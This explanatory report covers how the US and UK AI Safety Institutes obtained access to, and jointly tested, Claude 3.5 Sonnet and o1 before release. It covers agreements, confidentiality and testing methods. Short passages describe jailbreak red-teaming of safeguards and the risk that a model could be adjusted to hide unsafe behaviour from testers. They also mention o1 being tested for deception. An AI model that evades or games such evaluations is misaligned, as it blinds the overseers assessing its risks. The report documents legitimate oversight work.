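# How the US and UK AI Safety Institutes divided tasks and shared model access

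## The two institutes and what testing before release involves

In late 2024 the US and UK governments, each through its own AI Safety Institute, jointly tested two AI models before their public release. Anthropic, a US company, released the first, an upgraded version of its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, released the second, o1, on 5 December. For each model, the institutes ran separate tests and then published a single technical report, the joint report. Neither institute had the legal power to make a company hand over a model. They relied on voluntary access agreements, under which a developer (the company that makes a model) lets an institute test it.

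### The institutes in 2024

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute (US AISI) one day before the UK announced its own (UK AISI), according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The UK launched its institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the first AI Safety Summit, and the two sides already described themselves as partners in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK institute was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, to reflect what Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, called a focus on serious risks "with security implications". The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

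The British institute had a head start because it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced in April 2023. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ian Hogarth, who chaired both bodies, recalled in UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the department had one AI researcher in June 2023. The institute had two dozen researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024.

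US AISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It became operational only in early 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes the institute as created by the executive branch through administrative change, without formal authorization by Congress. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorize it.

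The two institutes also had very different budgets. ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from another advocacy group, records that NIST received $10 million to set up the US institute in fiscal year 2024, while NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent. CSIS put the UK budget at about £50 million ($65 million) a year. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the ratio at around ten to one, but it used £100 million as the British figure. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes that sum as the initial investment in the taskforce, not a yearly budget. On annual figures the ratio was nearer six to one. Headcounts are less certain. CSIS estimated that each of the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff in autumn 2024. That is too low for the UK, which had 30-odd technical researchers in May, and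 probably describes the US institute better.

Neither institute had regulatory powers. The UK government stated at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. NIST is also a non-regulatory agency, and its notices have no legal force, according to a survey of its work by Japan's information technology promotion agency (IPA, 2024). This left both institutes in the awkward position of depending on the goodwill of the companies they were examining. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the developers, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime.

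The US institute partly made up for its smaller staff with its connections. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024), its parent body, listed among the institute's assets NIST's record in measurement, a consortium of over 280 outside organisations, and offices in San Francisco and Washington. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US civilian networks, also helped the institute by reading through records of o1's attempts at hacking exercises. In November 2024 the institute became chair of TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security, according to the software trade association SIIA. UK AISI had the advantage in people and tools. It had written Inspect, an open-source software framework for running tests on models, which US AISI used to build the agents for its own o1 hacking tests.

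### From the developer's server to a result

Work on pre-deployment testing, meaning testing before a model's public release, starts before anyone at the institute uses the model. UK AISI's essay on method, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes a form of preregistration in which staff design the experiments, draft the report of results and have both approved in advance, so that little remains to be decided once testing begins. They use one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

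The developer then gives testers access to a snapshot, a particular version of the unreleased model. This starts the testing window, which lasts until the model's release. The developer may keep working on the model during this window, so the snapshot can differ from what the public gets. The o1 snapshot, for instance, lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the released model, and it had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers.

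Testers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. They do not receive the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the neural network and the developer's most valuable property. Remote access limits what a government can safely ask, so UK testers kept classified information out of their prompts. Irving told TIME that they worked around this by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice on the first can give it on the second.

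Testers then do a trial run. In their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described running early versions of the tests on a "development set" of tasks, checking the results by hand, and adjusting prompts and software where technical faults limited the model's performance, before running the full set. The aim is elicitation, which means getting the best performance the model is capable of. Testers keep the practice tasks separate from the final ones because tuning and scoring on the same tasks would inflate the result.

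Question sets are the easiest tests to run. The model might answer several hundred multiple-choice questions about interpreting DNA sequences, which a computer can mark immediately. Open-ended questions reveal more but are harder to mark. For these, UK AISI had experts write marking guides and used a second language model to apply them. The institute checked that model's marks against those of human experts.

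Other tests run the model as an agent, giving it software tools and running it in a loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command in a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model finishes the task or reaches a preset limit. Many of the hacking tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer and is scored only on whether it submits the right string. In its o1 tests, US AISI gave the model ten attempts at each such task and up to 100 messages per attempt.

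Repeated attempts call for a particular kind of score. Pass@N is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in N attempts:

Pass@N = (number of tasks with at least one success in N attempts) ÷ (number of tasks)

Suppose the imaginary model attempts each of 20 tasks ten times. It solves six tasks every time, four tasks once in ten tries, and the other ten never. Its Pass@10 is 10/20, or 50 percent, while its average success rate on a single attempt is 64/200, or 32 percent. Pass@10 is the relevant figure when a user can easily tell whether an attempt has worked and try again, as an intruder can. Both figures are rough because there are so few tasks. Both joint reports use the standard error, which is roughly the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For this Pass@10, it is about 11 percentage points either way and mostly reflects which tasks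 the testers happened to choose.

Experts probe the model to learn what scores leave out. A biologist or security specialist works with it, or reads the record of its work, and judges where it is strong and where it gets stuck. UK AISI used "red teaming" for experts exploring either a model's abilities or its protections, whereas NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* uses "qualitative probing" for the study of abilities and "red teaming" only for attacks on the protections. The most laborious method is the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with, for example, only an internet search.

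Those protections, called safeguards, are training and filters meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. Specialists test them with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a forbidden answer out of the model, and record how often the jailbreaks succeed. Safeguards also complicate all the other tests. If the model refuses a question about a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered, and a determined user may later get past the refusal. UK AISI therefore considered it important for testers to also have a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

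A score of 50 percent is hard to interpret alone, so the testers give the same tasks to reference models already on the market and, where possible, compare the results with those of human experts. If a released model does equally well, the new one probably adds little danger in that area. In the Claude exercise, however, US AISI and UK AISI had tuned their agents particularly to Anthropic's models. The tuning made the institutes less likely to miss a real jump in ability, but it could also produce differences in scores that did not reflect ability.

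How much of this fits into three weeks depends on how thorough the testing is. UK AISI estimated that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests with more manual work and some expert red teaming take another one to two weeks. Full expert red teaming and human uplift studies can take several weeks more, so the imaginary developer would probably release its model before they were finished. The institute planned to begin the slower tests only if the quicker ones found something worrying, and acknowledged that it did not yet know how often the quicker tests would miss a danger that the slower ones would catch.

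When testing ends, the institute gives its findings to the developer, ideally before release. The findings are not a pass or a fail. In their joint report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned readers against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had given the same caution about the Claude results.

### Why test before release, and why together

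Testing can still be useful to a government even if it cannot certify a model. The UK government argued for founding its institute on the grounds that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody outside could verify it, and that only governments could run tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons and other threats. Testing before release also lets a developer repair a weak safeguard before millions of people have the model, and gives officials some warning of what is coming.

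A sceptic would reply that a warning may change nothing if the institute cannot make the developer act on it. TIME observed that UK AISI had yet to prove that its testing made AI systems safer, and that it often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them. Ilott and Leung answered that evaluations give governments an empirical basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". That is a fair defence of testing as a way to inform governments, but a weaker defence of it as a way to make a particular model safer, which in 2024 remained up to the model's developer.

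CSIS pointed to two reasons for the governments to cooperate: the savings from not duplicating research and the need for shared definitions, since institutes did not yet agree on what terms such as "red teaming" covered. Hogarth expected a network of institutes to simplify matters for companies, which would otherwise face separate requests from each government. The two institutes also had different strengths. The UK institute had a larger budget and an earlier start, but Britain had little jurisdiction over the companies, which were mostly based in the United States. The US institute was in the same country as most of the developers and had ready access to US security agencies. Two teams testing the same model independently can also catch each other's mistakes.

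Joint work also has drawbacks. It takes up staff time, which both institutes were short of, and CSIS noted that the law may restrict what institutes can tell each other about a company's model. The UK–US memorandum of understanding of 1 April 2024 committed the two governments to cooperation between their institutes, but it did not oblige any developer to deal with both.

### What the public record contains

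The main evidence on how the arrangement worked is the pair of joint reports, which set out methods and results at length. The other sources are short government announcements, the developers' own accounts and UK AISI's essay on method, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), which covers the institute's general practice and not these two exercises. Some gaps in this evidence are deliberate. UK AISI says in the essay that it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test, and that it publishes only a selection of its results.

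The access agreements are the largest gap in the public record. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published in August 2024, describes the purpose of the agency's memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI as access to major new models before and after release, but does not include their text. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, which suggests a separate agreement with each. Readers have to infer from how the tests ran whether those agreements let one institute pass a snapshot, or its findings, to the other.

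## How each institute obtained its own access agreements, 2023 to August 2024

The UK won promises of access from developers more than a year before the United States had its own agreement. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. TIME reported that Sunak got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. The officials belonged to a taskforce, then about a month old, that later became UK AISI.

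### The promises of 2023

Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, made the deal public on 12 June, saying that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Early access presumably meant access before public release, but priority access could mean only being served ahead of other users once a model was on sale. Because of the word "or", a company could offer only priority access and still keep its promise. Sunak did not say how long before a release the access would begin, or whether it covered every new model. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

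According to TIME, UK officials had negotiated the wording of the agreement with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street had to work out what it meant. The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies considered this out of the question, partly because other governments, democratic or not, could then ask for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

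The government also wanted to keep its tests secret, because a company whose staff could watch them might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests on their servers and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. TIME's article is the only detailed account of these talks, and it relies partly on unnamed insiders.

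The companies' own papers from that autumn were more reserved than Sunak's speech. Before the November summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, which it later posted as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) explained that outsiders used OpenAI's most capable models through an API, which let their software send requests to OpenAI's servers, and that only Microsoft, its partner, received the weights. The paper described how OpenAI had let an outside research group, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 before release, but it did not mention access for the UK government.

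Google DeepMind came closer to confirming the promise. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the company was working with the British taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers". The company did not name the researchers, and its statement falls well short of a promise to submit each new model to the government before release.

The summit then produced *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that no company signed. In it, the UK government set out the outcome of a session attended by eleven governments (counting the European Union) and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models, and agreed that tests for dangerous abilities should take place both before and after a developer deploys a model. The statement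 does not commit any company to give a government a model.

The text divided the work between governments. Each government accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluated the models developed within its own country. Governments would then plan to share the outcomes with other countries where the model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Under that scheme, the United States would have tested American models and passed the results to the UK. The text also preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory, which left room for the UK to test American models itself.

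Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told a UK parliamentary committee that there was a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", and in the same answer ruled out an AI bill for that session. Scully (2023) went furthest in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a ministerial statement made a week after the summit. Scully welcomed "commitments" from the companies present to let the new institute test their models before deployment, and to work with other countries' institutes, including the American one.

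In the government's press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was "excited to see" it launch, but neither of them mentioned giving it access to a model.

Ministers may have been reporting private assurances that the companies preferred not to publish. TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting makes this plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is no similar account for the other companies at Bletchley, such as Meta, Microsoft or xAI. By May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute itself wrote, more mildly, that countries and leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". That matches the chair's statement and is probably the safest description of what the companies as a group had accepted in public.

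### The UK–US memorandum of April 2024

The two governments treated their institutes as partners from the start, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised at the Bletchley summit that the two would work "in lockstep". The governments set out some of the details in the memorandum of 1 April 2024. Its full text does not appear to be public, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its key elements.

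In the summary, the governments say what they and their institutes "intend" to do, a word officials usually choose to avoid creating a legal obligation. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods, infrastructure and processes. They also planned to collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges.

The memorandum's only concrete promise on testing was at least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible" model. Anyone can test a model that is already on the market, so the two governments could promise this without asking a developer. Neither government controlled access to unreleased models, so they could not promise to test those together. The joint tests of autumn 2024 therefore went beyond the memorandum's minimum, and they depended on agreements that the developers had not yet signed with the US institute at the time of the memorandum.

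The memorandum's most important clause for the later tests said that the institutes intended to share information across all their activities, but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts matters most because a developer can make confidentiality a condition of access. An institute that tests an unreleased model learns things that the developer wants to keep from competitors, such as how capable the model is and which attacks defeat its safeguards. If UK AISI has accepted a confidentiality condition, the memorandum does not override it, and US AISI receives only what the developer's terms allow, and vice versa. Although the memorandum was between two governments, each developer could in effect decide how much of it applied to its own models.

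National law would protect much of this information even if an agreement did not mention it. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for trade secrets and for information received in confidence, and a company can also sue for breach of confidence. A transfer is much less likely to break these rules if the developer has approved it. The rules also help explain why so little paperwork is public. TIME reported that UK AISI often withheld its findings, citing security and intellectual property.

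### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024

Within three months of the memorandum, UK AISI shared with US AISI the results of a pre-deployment test of Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model in June 2024 and disclosed the test and the sharing of results in the accompanying *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which described the tested version as "near-final." Both institutes tested an upgraded version of the model that autumn.

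Anthropic said only that results were passed to the Americans, and there is no evidence that US staff used the model before its release. US AISI had no access agreement with Anthropic at the time, so it learned about an American company's new model from a British government body, the reverse of what the Bletchley statement had envisaged.

The legal basis for the transfer is not entirely clear. Anthropic described it as "part of a Memorandum of Understanding", made possible by the partnership between the institutes the governments had announced earlier that year, and cited the US Commerce Department's press release on that partnership. Anthropic probably meant the April memorandum, which had a clause on sharing information, but it could have meant a separate document that the partnership had made possible. The company evidently did not object to the transfer, since it announced it itself.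 Outsiders cannot tell whether its agreement with UK AISI already allowed results to go to the Americans or whether it gave permission for this one occasion.

Anthropic did not say which tests the UK institute ran, how long they took or what they found. It also did not say whether US AISI received scores, full records of the model's answers or only a summary. The addendum describes the transfer of results as already complete, so US AISI probably had them by the time of the release or very soon afterwards. Anthropic based its conclusion that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm on its own assessments.

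Neither the law nor Anthropic's internal policy required the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under that policy, Anthropic ran its full set of safety tests when a new model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had tested in full. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the threshold, so the policy did not require the full tests. Anthropic wrote that it considered regular testing before a release important anyway, and linked this to the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House, the G7 and the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

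Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, called Anthropic's submission "a rare move" and reported that this was understood to be only the second model any developer had submitted to the institute, "despite developer promises". UK AISI confirmed to MLex that it had tested the model and said it would publish part of the results at some point. Hersey understood that the institute had so far received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The earlier model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME the institute had tested before release. Two of them added that the test had found no significant, previously unknown risks. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had not submitted a model in the year since Sunak announced its promise.

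The depth of UK AISI's access to Claude can only be inferred. The commentator Zach Stein-Perlman, in a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, concluded that the institute "only got maximally shallow access", meaning roughly what an ordinary user would have. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had provided it. He also noted that Anthropic, in the addendum, credited "internal research techniques" for the answers it obtained on topics the model would normally refuse to discuss, which suggests that outsiders did not have those techniques. By contrast, Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. If Stein-Perlman's inference is correct, the test could have missed dangerous abilities that users, with far more time and better methods, would later uncover.

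Neither reason is conclusive. Anthropic's document was mostly about its own results and gave UK AISI's work only two sentences, so the fact that it didn't mention deeper access proves little. The word "internal" described Anthropic's own work, not what it gave the institute. Stein-Perlman's view does have some independent support. UK AISI's Geoffrey Irving told TIME the following January that "with the current level of access", some experiments could be done only inside the companies. But he was talking about ruling out dangers in general, not about this test, so shallow access remains likely but unproven.

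### The US agreements of August 2024

Two months later, on 29 August 2024, NIST announced that US AISI had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it called the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. Each gave the institute a framework for receiving "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not define "major" or say how far ahead of a release access would begin or what form it would take. It was hardly more specific on these points than Sunak had been in his speech, though it did commit to access "prior to and following" release, where Sunak had said "early or priority".

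The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating models' abilities and risks and on reducing those risks. NIST added that the US institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at UK AISI. This is the clearest sign before the autumn that the British would take part in the American work, though the announcement presents it as the US institute's plan, not as a term the companies had accepted.

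Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memorandums as "non-legally binding". Such documents usually are, but the description does not settle whether the confidentiality terms were binding. Companies and public bodies often combine a loose statement of cooperation with a strict non-disclosure agreement. A developer could then stop providing models while the institute still had to keep what it knew about earlier ones confidential. Nobody can tell whether that happened here without the texts of the agreements.

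The two companies entered the agreements voluntarily and presented them as useful to themselves as well as to the public. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told Jackson that the company would draw on the institute's "wide expertise" to test its models before widespread deployment. In a post quoted by SC Media, Clark said he looked forward to testing Anthropic's next model with US AISI and called third-party testing an important part of the field. He also presented the agreement as a continuation of the British test in June. Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* reported that Anthropic was already sharing some of its models with UK AISI, so the American agreement extended an existing practice to a second government.

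OpenAI put more weight on national leadership. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the institute had "a critical role to play in defining U.S. leadership" in responsible AI development, and hoped that their work together would give the rest of the world a framework to build on. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was blunter, writing in a post quoted by SC Media that the "US needs to continue to lead!" He also said he was happy to have agreed to testing before release and thought it "important that this happens at the national level" for "many reasons".

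Altman did not list the reasons, but the timing suggests that one was SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The state's legislature passed it in the same week as the announcement, and it was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would have penalised companies that broke its rules, whereas a voluntary memorandum imposed no penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to Californian lawmakers with their concerns. Jackson read Altman's words as a "sly dig" at the bill. That is reasonable, though the remark could also reflect a simple preference for dealing with Washington over Sacramento or London. Anthropic took a different position on the bill and, according to SC Media, had helped to secure amendments meant to reduce the burden on developers.

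Both companies had already made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and joined the US institute's consortium in February 2024. NIST said the agreements built on those commitments and on President Biden's executive order on AI, which had led to the institute's creation. In January 2025, TIME wrote that the US institute might be better placed than its British partner to secure access to the most powerful models on its own if it had to, because the companies were American.

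### The UK's agreements with the same companies

Much less is known about the British agreements. The UK government announced in 2023 that developers had promised access, but it made no announcement comparable to NIST's when it turned that promise into working arrangements. TIME mentioned the "voluntary agreements that currently exist" between the government and the developers but did not describe their terms. The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies that Anthropic had an agreement by June 2024.

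OpenAI's arrangement seems to have taken longer. When it released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it announced that it had recently formalised agreements with both institutes. This is consistent with Hersey's report that UK AISI had received no OpenAI model by June. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that by mid-November, an OpenAI model was among the 16 the institute had tested. Officials said developers cooperated because the institute was "world leading". They still wanted to work with more companies, and Hersey expected the government's promised legislation to make this easier.

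Later British governments have been no more open about access. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings, records in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) a question about whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". In March, in another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, he pointed out that the government had published its memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those memorandums concern wider cooperation with industry, such as Anthropic's development of an assistant for the government's website. They are separate from the access arrangements of 2023 and 2024, whose texts do not appear to be public.

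The table lists the documents and promises in force by the end of August 2024, plus OpenAI's agreement with the UK, which took effect shortly afterwards.

| Parties | Document or promise | Date | What it permits | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Commitment announced by Sunak | 12 June 2023 | "Early or priority access" for research and safety | Speech only |
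| Eleven governments and ten companies | Bletchley statement on testing | 2 November 2023 | Collaboration on testing; governments to share outcomes where appropriate | Yes |
| UK and US governments | UK–US memorandum | 1 April 2024 | Shared methods, a joint test of a public model, and information-sharing within laws and contracts | Official summary only |
| UK AISI with individual developers | Voluntary access agreements | Anthropic by June 2024; OpenAI by September 2024 | Testing before release; other terms unknown | No |
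| US AISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI | One memorandum with each company | Announced 29 August 2024 | Access before and after release; joint research | Announcement only |

### What each institute could pass to the other

These documents allow a partial reconstruction of what the institutes could share with each other. Their own methods were the easiest to share, because each government owned the test questions, marking guides and software that its staff had written, and the memorandum called for common methods and infrastructure. Developers had little reason to object, except where they had contributed material themselves. The main obstacle would have been secrecy law, for tests that drew on classified knowledge of weapons.

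UK AISI had no copy of the model to forward, because it reached a snapshot through the developer's servers. It could in theory have let American colleagues use its connection, but that would have given an unreleased product to people with whom the developer had no agreement, which confidentiality terms normally forbid. British staff could also have put American questions to the model and sent back the answers. Nothing in the record suggests that they did either in June 2024. From August, the US institute did not need such workarounds for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because it could ask the companies directly.

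Test results are harder to classify because they are the institute's own work but reveal facts about the developer's product. An agreement could leave the institute free to share them, treat them as the developer's confidential information, or permit sharing with named partners. The June test shows that UK AISI could share results with US AISI in at least one case. By the end of August, there was no precedent for sharing in the opposite direction. NIST's plan to give feedback jointly with UK AISI implies that it expected to discuss findings with them, but how much detail US AISI could disclose depended on memorandums that outsiders have not seen.

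A developer's agreements with the two institutes did not have to have the same terms. If a developer allowed UK AISI to share its results with US AISI but barred US AISI from sharing in return, only the US institute would see both sets of results, and neither government would have broken the memorandum. A developer could also withhold a model from one institute altogether, as Anthropic reportedly did to the UK with Mythos 5.1 in 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute with access could then help its partner only as far as its own agreement with that developer allowed.

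A full joint test before release therefore required a developer willing to deal with both institutes and let them compare findings. In autumn 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI met both conditions. Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release, but US AISI had announced no agreement with it, which may be why neither of the two joint exercises involved a Google model.

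## How models were handed over and how long testing took, autumn 2024

By September 2024, both institutes had agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI could give them unreleased models to test. No public document describes a model being handed over. Readers can reconstruct what testers did with a model snapshot from the published accounts, but can learn much less about the terms on which testers received it or how long they had.

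### Receiving and protecting a snapshot

Both institutes almost certainly accessed the snapshots through an API, the same kind of software connection that paying customers use. Their agents depended on API access. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI explain that they used each model's API to specify how it should format its commands so that their software could run them. In the o1 system card, its published account of the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2024) wrote that outside experts accessed unreleased versions through either the API or a "sampling interface", presumably a page for entering prompts and reading the answers. OpenAI mentioned the institutes separately and said only that they had tested "a version of the o1 model".

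Nobody has disclosed whether each institute had its own connection. The joint report refers to a single pre-release version throughout, so the two teams probably tested the same snapshot.

In its October 2024 essay on early lessons from testing, UK AISI described how it protects sensitive material. It divided its staff into groups with different levels of access. Each group had a named list of members, who saw sensitive material only if they needed it for their work. Staff used code names for the company and the exercise in technical preparations and in messages about the test, so a colleague outside the team who saw a message would not learn which developer had a new model coming. Competitors and investors would like to have that information.

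The institute also followed the government's existing procedures for commercially sensitive information and added measures of its own. It regularly staged attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses, with help from government security experts, and it secured its staff's devices. It had to protect its testers' findings as well as the developer's secrets, because testers learn how to get harmful answers out of a model and how to defeat its safeguards. UK AISI warned that their work might also produce a system more dangerous than the one they received.

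The UK institute also needed to keep some information from the developer. According to TIME, its staff used harmless substitutes for dangerous material when testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The October essay again listed guarantees against logging among testers' needs. The companies had accepted such guarantees in 2023. It is unknown whether the US institute had the same guarantee.

US AISI does not appear to have published an equivalent account of its handling rules. In a podcast interview, Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the institute, described the agreements as a way to help companies identify risks early (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). She said the institute had focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on cyberattacks, and on models that help to develop other models.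 Her account does not cover who could open a snapshot or where staff kept the results. The Trade Secrets Act bound the American staff, and the institute may well have had detailed internal rules that it never released.

### The access testers asked for and what they received

In its essay, UK AISI asked for a helpful-only version of a model as well as the version intended for release. It also asked to be able to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the testers choose. Testers can measure how much protection a filter adds by turning it off. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not reveal.

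The institute also asked for regular discussions, before and during testing, with the company staff who knew the model best. It hoped to learn which techniques got the best performance from the model, which safeguards the company planned to use and how the model had scored in the company's own tests. Those scores would have helped the institute check its testing software. If a company's agent solved 60 percent of a set of tasks and the institute's agent solved 20 percent, the institute's software would probably be at fault. The institute had not yet decided how much to tell the company in return. It wanted to explain its results well enough for the company to trust them and fix problems, without revealing its full methods, and it was still working out how to share findings related to national security.

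The institute did not receive the model's weights. Irving told TIME that it would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them. At the time it had neither the equipment nor the expertise to study them.

The joint reports contain evidence of only a small part of the access UK AISI wanted. Their general methods sections describe testers changing the prompts, the software around the model and the randomness of its answers, all of which an ordinary customer can do. Those sections do not mention a helpful-only version, switchable safeguards or fine-tuning.

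*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. Access is "black-box" when testers can only send inputs and read outputs, "grey-box" when they can also see some of the model's internal values or fine-tune it on their own data, and "white-box" when they can fully examine and alter its internal workings. Access to a helpful-only version still counts as black-box, because testers see only its answers. The British request therefore combined generous black-box access with one grey-box item, fine-tuning. The methods the institutes describe require only the simplest black-box access.

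The o1 snapshot partly met the British request, because it lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. OpenAI also had "pre-mitigation" versions of o1, deliberately left without safety training, which it used in its own risk assessment. It could have supplied one of these, but OpenAI does not state in its system card whether it did. In the Claude exercise, one of the institutes' four areas of testing was attacking the model's safeguards, so the snapshot they received must have had some. They may also have received a second version without them.

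The testers may also have seen less of o1's reasoning than of Claude's. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI say that most models begin their output with a "chain of thought", a written account of their reasoning about what to do next. In the o1 report, they mention only "output" at the same step. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from Apollo Research, which tested the same model for deceptive behaviour, so Apollo had to ask the model for short summaries instead. OpenAI probably treated the institutes the same way, though no document confirms it.

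The institutes may also have had more access than they reported, since they state in both joint reports that UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings. A helpful-only version would have been most useful for testing biology, because models often refuse questions about pathogens. If either company supplied one, the best evidence of it might be in results that remain confidential.

### From trial run to final results

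UK AISI approved its experiments before the snapshot arrived but left the final prompts and settings open, because staff could choose them only after trying the model.

Before running the full set of tests on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI carried out a trial run on practice tasks, a manual review and repairs. In the final review, they found and corrected a small number of bugs in the test tasks.

The repairs remove obstacles such as a missing software package or an ambiguous instruction. Users will gradually find ways around these after release, so testers who leave them in place underestimate what the model can do in practice. UK AISI practised for its hacking tests on separate challenges in the same format as the test challenges.

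Testing o1 took longer because some faults remained after US AISI and UK AISI had completed the same trial run, manual review, repairs and full run. Staff returned to the practice tasks, made further repairs so the faults would occur less often, and ran the full set again. They then reviewed the new results and wrote their report.

This rerun must have used up a good part of the testing window. Cybench is a public collection of 40 hacking challenges, and US AISI allowed up to ten attempts per task and 100 messages per attempt. A full run could therefore take up to 40 × 10 × 100 = 40,000 messages, and a rerun could double that. Computers can run many attempts at once, so the message count does not translate directly into days. People need much longer to read the records and find the cause of each fault.

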